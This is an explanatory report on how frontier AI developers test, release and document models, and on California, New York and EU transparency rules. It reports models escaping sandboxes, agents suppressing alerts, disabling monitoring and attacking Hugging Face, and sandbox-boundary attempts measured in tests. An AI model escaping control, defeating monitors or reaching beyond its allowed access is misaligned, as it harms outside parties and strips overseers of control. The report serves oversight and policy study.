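# Release safety notes, deployment conditions and outside audits of frontier AI models

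## How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and adds protections where the results show they are needed. Release means making the model available outside the company, to selected customers or to everyone. The developer's own staff often use a model before its release, which is called internal deployment.

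When a developer releases a frontier model, it publishes a document on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. "Release safety note" is used here as a general term for such documents. The developer also sets deployment conditions, which are requirements that must hold for the release to start or continue, such as limits on who may use the model or which functions they get. Sometimes it also lets outsiders check its work. Outside evaluators test a model or its safeguards, while auditors check a developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard. The account below follows the order of the work to show where each of these fits. It mainly uses the example of OpenAI, which has published a good deal about its own procedure, and turns to Anthropic where Anthropic's practice differs.

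### From finished training to public use

Testing starts from a safety framework, a standing company policy on which abilities require which safeguards and who decides on release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the companies named capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which further safeguards are required. Nine also set out when or how often they would test, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

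OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, describes two rounds of testing. The first is a suite of evaluations that staff can run at scale, which measure proxies for a dangerous ability against scores fixed in advance. A result can help to rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but it can't prove that it has. The second round uses slower methods, such as tests by third parties and red-teaming, in which human experts try to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get better results from the same model. It then makes a "holistic judgment", and reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI runs this whole process itself. It writes that it "may" seek outside experts' input but doesn't commit to doing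 so, and the public sees no results until the company publishes them.

The results shape the developer's choice of safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can exempt vetted users from this screening. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) arranged such measures in four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of what got through, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's protections). Each layer should catch some of what the previous one missed.

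OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has been rewriting that framework since August 2026, after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Safeguards on that scale are expensive, and the people who must approve them are also responsible for the budget. Outsiders can usually read a description of the chosen safeguards later and try to break them on the public product, but they don't see which alternatives the company rejected.

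The next stage is internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees can let the model reach the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the same post. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend) and on monitoring, which it applies to every internal deployment that uses tools. The Safety Advisory Group may also review decisions about internal deployment.

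A model can cause harm before it is released. IT之家 reported that on 20 September 2026 a model still in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and got limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic describes one of its main worries about this stage in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is that a model in heavy use within an AI company has the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence that staff use to judge its safety. Yet outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other stage, because they have no product to try and often no public document to read.

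The release decision depends on residual risk, the risk the developer judges to remain once safeguards are in place. If that risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without adding measures to reduce it. When OpenAI accepts the risk, it writes a justification that includes the foreseeable circumstances in which the justification would fail. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment or ask for more tests, and leadership makes the final decision (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

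Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. The February 2026 version added a step for decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. For these decisions, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing directors, must approve the company's risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic states that since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of such a report, and that the Trust approves the choice of reviewer.

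A developer can also release a model under deployment conditions, such as limits on its functions, users or continued use. For example, suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software. It could release the model to the public with that function blocked, give the full version to forty vetted security firms, and commit to withdrawing the full version if monitoring shows a customer attacking systems it does not own. A developer can also delay a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which followed a White House meeting in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept those rules from the public.

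The developer publishes the release safety note when it releases the model. The note is the public's first and often only chance to read why the company thought the model safe enough, and the company selects what goes into it. When outside evaluators have taken part, OpenAI includes summaries of their findings in its own document and supports them in publishing fuller accounts after a "confidentiality and accuracy review", according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Readers therefore normally first see the evaluators' work described in the developer's words.

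Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. OpenAI combines automated detection with human review and investigations, and accepts reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. When staff confirm an incident, they find its cause and then determine whether the law requires them to report it. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if it counts the model as similarly safe or safer under the European rules. At this stage, the public learns mostly about incidents that the company discloses or that a victim notices.

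### One document under many names

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, and Google publishes model cards. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note, and other developers issue a safety overview. The European Union's code of practice uses the term "Safety and Security Model Report", and California's frontier AI act uses "Transparency Report". OpenAI treats these two as the same thing and publishes details of the same assessments in its system cards. All of these documents count here as release safety notes. The term excludes safety frameworks, which are policies that apply across models. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a borderline case because one report can cover all the models the company has deployed.

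Researchers proposed the model card in 2018–19 as a short, readable account of what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta then formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises across the whole chain from data to model to product, and that describing the model alone misses much of it. Its cards, 22 at one count, explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name differently. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes their cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as records of safety testing, with sections on red-teaming and, in OpenAI's case, on evaluations by outside groups. The longest such cards now run to several hundred pages. The paper also criticises the cards for lacking a standard structure, which makes it hard to compare different companies' products.

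The terms for outside reviewers are just as imprecise. In September 2026 six companies promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the joint text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. Two months later OpenAI gave four organisations access to unreleased models and internal records and called them "assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's task fits more than one of these labels. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will examine four claims, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions and that monitors would detect reasoning behind any such attempt. Checking claims against evidence is an auditor's work, but Apollo will partly do it by running its own tests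 on the models, as an evaluator would.

### The companies concerned

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge made in September 2026 on internal controls and outside checks, gives a first list of developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six are also among METR's twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The other six are Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, so a list drawn from the Accord leaves out at least two very large firms with such frameworks.

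Nvidia is an unusual signatory. It makes the chips on which much of the industry trains its models, but it trains no leading model of its own, and the Accord concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models". Its reasons for signing can only be inferred. One plausible reason is its place in the supply chain; it also attended the White House meeting in August with the companies whose models the new framework was meant to cover. Another is that it sells or gives away tools for controlling AI. The day before OpenAI published new guidelines for safer training, Nvidia offered an open-source platform for keeping AI agents inside their sandboxes, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. After the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of creating technology both for AI's capabilities and for its safety, Duball reported in *White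 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

However, Nvidia's safety framework does not fit the sequence described above well. METR found that it has neither capability thresholds nor an evaluation schedule. An auditor would therefore have less of a release decision to examine at Nvidia than at the other five companies, and perhaps more reason to look at the tools Nvidia supplies to them.

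### Who holds the evidence

The company that develops a frontier model holds the evidence about it, decides whether to release it and gains from the release, from the first test to the last incident report. For example, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often simulated attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates on the way to an answer. The attacks worked 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, as first protected, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI built and ran the attack and chose to publish the result. The figures may well be right, but nobody without the same access can repeat the test.

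Some evidence suggests that the prospect of gain affects decisions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, ITPro reported. Duball summarises a New York Times report on company emails in which OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing, months before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The first is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the second comes from a partial record. The 11-day halt and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence on the other side, because both delayed OpenAI while it was racing competitors.

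Competition makes the problem worse even for a well-meaning company. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, rivals with weaker protections could set the pace, so it declines to commit unconditionally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide whose safety arguments are adequate. No system of third-party review covers all frontier developers today.

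The three tools are partial substitutes for it. In a release safety note, the developer puts its claims and some of its evidence in writing, so others can compare them with its earlier promises and with what happens later. A deployment condition turns a finding about risk into a limit that the developer must keep to both at launch and afterwards. In an audit, someone who neither built the model nor decides on its release examines evidence that only the developer would otherwise see.

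## What the law requires a developer to publish

A developer chooses most of what goes into its release safety note, but the law now sets a minimum. California's rules have applied since January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a binding act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with it.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a different approach. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

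*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements fall on this group. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than money raised, a laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would count as an ordinary frontier developer, however capable its model.

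Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which includes releasing it to selected customers but not giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate it. In the earlier hypothetical example of a model offered in full to forty security firms, the report would be due by the time the first firm got access.

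The law does not require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model internally. A large developer must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card, as OpenAI does. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a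 developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
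- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Many harms fall outside this definition. For example, SB 53 does not require a transparency report to cover whether a model hurts children or gives adults dangerous medical advice. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT does both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

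A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody outside the company approves the redaction beforehand. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave out a detail without having to mark a redaction.

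SB 53 also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Only large developers face a penalty, although the prohibition on misleading statements about risk covers smaller ones too. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

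### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed changes with the legislature to bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

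The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats almost word for word California's definitions, its rules on redaction and on the contents and timing of the transparency report, and its ban on false statements. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer whose report complies with California's law should need to add little to it for New York.

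The main differences are in enforcement. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the system. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

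The act's wording on safety frameworks is also slightly stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" subjects such as capability thresholds and outside assessment, whereas in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives a new office within its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, and the office may consider additional publication requirements. This could be the most important difference, because the office could require developers to publish more than summaries without the legislature passing a new act.

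National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's registration portal is open. The state announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that also requires audits.

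### The European Model Report

The European rules cover more models and require a much fuller document, but most of it goes to a regulator. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. It can show this by following the July 2025 Code of Practice, whose safety chapter commits signatories to writing a Safety and Security Model Report. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that do not sign must comply with the act by other means.

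The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim version without delay.

In the report, the developer describes the model and its expected uses, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It documents how it identified and analysed the risks, and what its safeguards can't do. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The developer must include either reports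 from independent outside evaluators or a justification for having used none. California asks only for a summary of such assessments, while the Code asks for the reasoning and some of the raw material.

Signatories to the Code have to publish at most a summary of the report, and only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. In California, the public and the state receive the same document at release. A company that sells the same model in both places has to meet both sets of rules, so Europeans can also read what it has to publish in California.

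Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for breaches of the AI Act, but not of the Code, and for incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

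| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Deploying a new or substantially modified model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, with a connection to New York | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
| **Deadline** | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | By market placement; up to 15 business days later with an interim report and the AI Office's acceptance |
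| **Contents** | Basic facts and conditions of use; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, results, evaluators' involvement and steps under the framework | The same | Model description, reasons for accepting the risk, risk analysis with samples, safeguards, outside reports |
| **Recipient** | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

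### How publication binds a company

In California and New York, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published the framework, failing to follow it is a violation that can lead to a fine, even if nobody is harmed.

A developer can still change its framework, even to lower its own standard, and it doesn't need either state's approval. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. But it can't safely release a model that breaches the framework in force at the time and then amend the text.

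An early dispute concerned the wording of one such promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, it treated the model as having "High" cyberattack ability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. It read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level, and argued that OpenAI had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It judged that this model had not shown that ability, and said it was confident it had complied.

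The watchdog's allegation is not a finding, and only the attorney general could have taken it to court. But if OpenAI meant the narrower rule, it could have made that clear before the release. Outsiders can't check a company against its framework if the company decides what the text means after the release.

A company's statements can also be used against it under older laws that apply to any business. These laws do not depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and they can cover blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend it to.

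### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of which is SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance.

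The statements at issue concern OpenAI's internal tests of experimental models. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and testing. It also alleges that agents escaped, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of this in the weeks before some of them attacked Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

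Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosing a failure can therefore help prove that an earlier assurance was misleading. This gives companies a reason to publish less, but also a reason to promise less.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, so the figure is better evidence of weak control than of harm to outsiders.

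The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation proven at trial. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, and the total would depend on how a court counted violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could well cost it more than the penalties.

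The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The reports and safeguards are relevant to OpenAI's conduct after the attack, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were accurate. In its complaint, California also disputes how open the company has been since the attack, and says OpenAI met the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted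 messages.

No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, from the following weekend, mentions no further step in the case.

The limits of SB 53 may help explain why the state turned to older laws. Tests inside a company don't trigger a transparency report. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack fits that description.

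### Who sets the standard

SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

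One person who wrote the report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. An adviser on the report has moved to OpenAI. Their inside knowledge of the field is a strength, but also a reason for some caution. The report does not present SB 53 as sufficient. It states that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

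The main objection is that the law lets companies set the standard they are held to. A developer can be penalised for breaking its own strict framework, while one that follows a weak framework complies. The law may also encourage vagueness, because each precise commitment gives a company another way to break its framework. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this worry, since OpenAI's defence relied on the ambiguity of its own text.

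Supporters can reply that published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and criticise the weak ones, and that the ban on misleading statements applies whatever the framework contains. This answers concerns about honesty, but it doesn't ensure that an honest company's safeguards are adequate. The European system goes further because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office receives their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

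California's SB 53 also provides few ways to verify what developers publish. It gives no agency a right to inspect a model or repeat a developer's tests, so the state depends heavily on people who already have access. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no such provisions for staff. The office it creates can write more detailed publication rules, but has no express power to reject a framework because its standard is too low.

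## Writing a release safety note, part by part

The law sets a minimum for what a release safety note must contain, but it doesn't set a common layout. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. Readers comparing two models must therefore first find the corresponding passages.

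Eleven parts are enough for a release safety note. For each part, the table gives invented examples of an empty statement and a usable one. The examples concern the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, which finds unknown flaws in software. Its developer offers full access to forty security firms.

| Part | Empty statement | Usable statement | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
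| **Model and version** | "We tested our latest model." | "We tested the version of 11 June and repeated the cyber tests on the released version." | Size, design and training methods |
| **Release and users** | "Available to customers worldwide." | "The public version can't search for flaws. Forty vetted security firms get the full version." | Customers' names |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | "Our tests raised no major concerns." | "The model beat the expert average in four of five tests on known biological weapons, so we treat that threshold as reached." | Test questions and the model's answers |
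| **Testers' effort** | "We tested the model extensively." | "Two specialists spent three weeks improving prompts and tools." | The prompts that worked best |
| **Tendencies** | "The model shares our values." | "It tried to leave its sandbox in 12 of 600 tests and reported this each time." | Test scenarios that the developer wants to reuse |
| **Safeguards** | "We use robust, layered protections." | "The classifier stopped 970 of 1,000 known attacks and wrongly blocked 12 of 1,000 ordinary questions." | Working attacks and classifier settings |
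| **Outside testing** | "Leading experts tested the model." | "A paid evaluator had ten days' access, tested cyber skills only and approved this summary." | Findings that would help an attacker |
| **Residual risk** | "The benefits outweigh the risks." | "A skilled attacker could still get past the classifier. We expect monitoring to catch this within a day." | Steps an attacker could copy |
| **Decision** | "After careful review, we are releasing the model." | "The chief executive approved the release on 2 July. One safety adviser wanted another month of tests." | Legal advice and junior employees' names |
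| **Known gaps** | "No test is perfect." | "We did not test the model on industrial software." | An open weakness, until the developer fixes it |
| **Revision** | "We will update this note as needed." | "We will revise this note within two weeks if anyone gets past the classifier repeatedly." | Nothing |

The last column is narrow because a developer can usually keep a method secret and still publish the result. If it withholds the questions in a weapons test, for example, it can still report the score and who set the questions.

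The main real example here is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September. Anthropic also publishes a shorter summary of each card on its website.

### The model and its users

A note needs to identify which version of the model the testers used. Developers can keep training a model during testing, so a result may describe an earlier version than the one customers get. The same model can also be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to users in special access programmes.

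Anthropic (2026) explains in its website summaries that it tested Mythos for catastrophic risks, without Fable's extra safeguards, to measure what the model itself could do. It also tested Opus 5.5 without its product safeguards. A high score in such a test therefore doesn't mean an ordinary customer can get the same help.

The way a model is released can change what users get. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is available from Anthropic and three large cloud providers, but that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A security team could therefore get worse results than the test scores for Opus 5.5 suggest. Anthropic plans to give more verified security professionals broader access, and biologists whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply to a separate programme. A safety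 note should describe these routes and any staged release. For example, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to give the model to a limited set of organisations first.

### Dangerous capabilities

For each threshold in the company's safety framework, this part needs a plain definition, the tests, the results and a judgement that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may have reached it.

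Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic's case for CB-1 is that it found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models it had already treated as over the threshold. "Treated as" matters because Anthropic wrote in its summary for Fable 5.1 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It applies the safeguards anyway, so it doesn't have to settle the question. Readers should therefore take "reached" as a precaution rather than a measurement.

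CB-2 is harder to report on because Anthropic has to show that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic relies mainly on experts who tested Opus 5.5 and found three weaknesses. The model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise missed. Anthropic concludes that the model can't substitute for scarce human experts. Listing these weaknesses is much more useful than only writing "not reached", because other experts could look for them and testers of the next model know what to check first.

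The argument also depends on Anthropic's earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and placed it below CB-2 too. If developers compare each model only with the last one, many small gains could add up to cross a threshold without any single note reporting a large one. A writer can guard against this by adding a fixed comparison, such as how a group of specialists performs on the same tasks.

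Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone would require, and these also restrict research abilities that could be used for good or harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released the same month, is on the same side of both thresholds but has narrower safeguards, because Anthropic judged it much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing new weapons. A note that listed only the thresholds would not explain this difference.

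Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a model that could replace whole groups of leading scientists or greatly speed up their research. The company gives two main reasons for placing Opus 5.5 below the threshold. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

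The first reason is stronger for an outside reader because it compares a result with a threshold, and the gap is wide. To judge that gap, the reader would need to know how many problems the test contained and why Anthropic chose 85%. Solving problems also tests engineering better than it tests the ability to choose what to research. The second reason depends on records that only Anthropic has, and AI's contribution is difficult to separate from that of more staff or computing power.

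Before this release, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, and that the company was "going on vibes". A score of 55.8% addresses part of this complaint because it leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the complaint could still be made about the estimate of pace.

### How hard the testers tried

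A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. For readers to tell which, the note has to state how much time and expertise the testers had, what tools and computing power they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they used a version with reduced safety training. A model without that reduction may fail a test simply because it refuses to take part. Anthropic used such a version of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to test how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

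A single detail of the set-up can change what a score means. In June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which had said that the model was limited to a million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in one test. The model actually had no limit. A reader who thought there was one could reasonably expect the model to score higher for a customer willing to pay for more tokens, which is less likely if the tokens were already unlimited.

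Developers don't need to test every model equally hard, but they should say where they tested less. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic states that it used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, with no human experts or participants, because the model was not among the most capable. Readers can disagree with that decision, but they couldn't have known about it if Anthropic had written only that the model was "less capable than Opus 5".

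Testing effort matters most when a note claims that something is absent. Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. This could be strong evidence if skilled attackers tested the model for months, but almost none if the testing took an afternoon. The writer should therefore describe the testing effort in the same paragraph as the claim.

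### What the model tends to do

This part covers what the model does when it has a choice: whether it deceives users, hides what it has done, crosses limits or behaves differently when it seems to be under test. Capability alone doesn't determine this behavior, since a capable model may still refuse to do harm and a less capable one may go beyond its instructions.

Anthropic tested how often Opus 5.5 tries to get out of its sandbox, using scenarios that another Claude model built to tempt it. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity because the model only read information, stopped at stronger barriers and clearly reported what it had done. Readers need this explanation to interpret the figure, because an attempt to secretly copy files would also have counted toward the 1.5% but would have led them to a very different conclusion.

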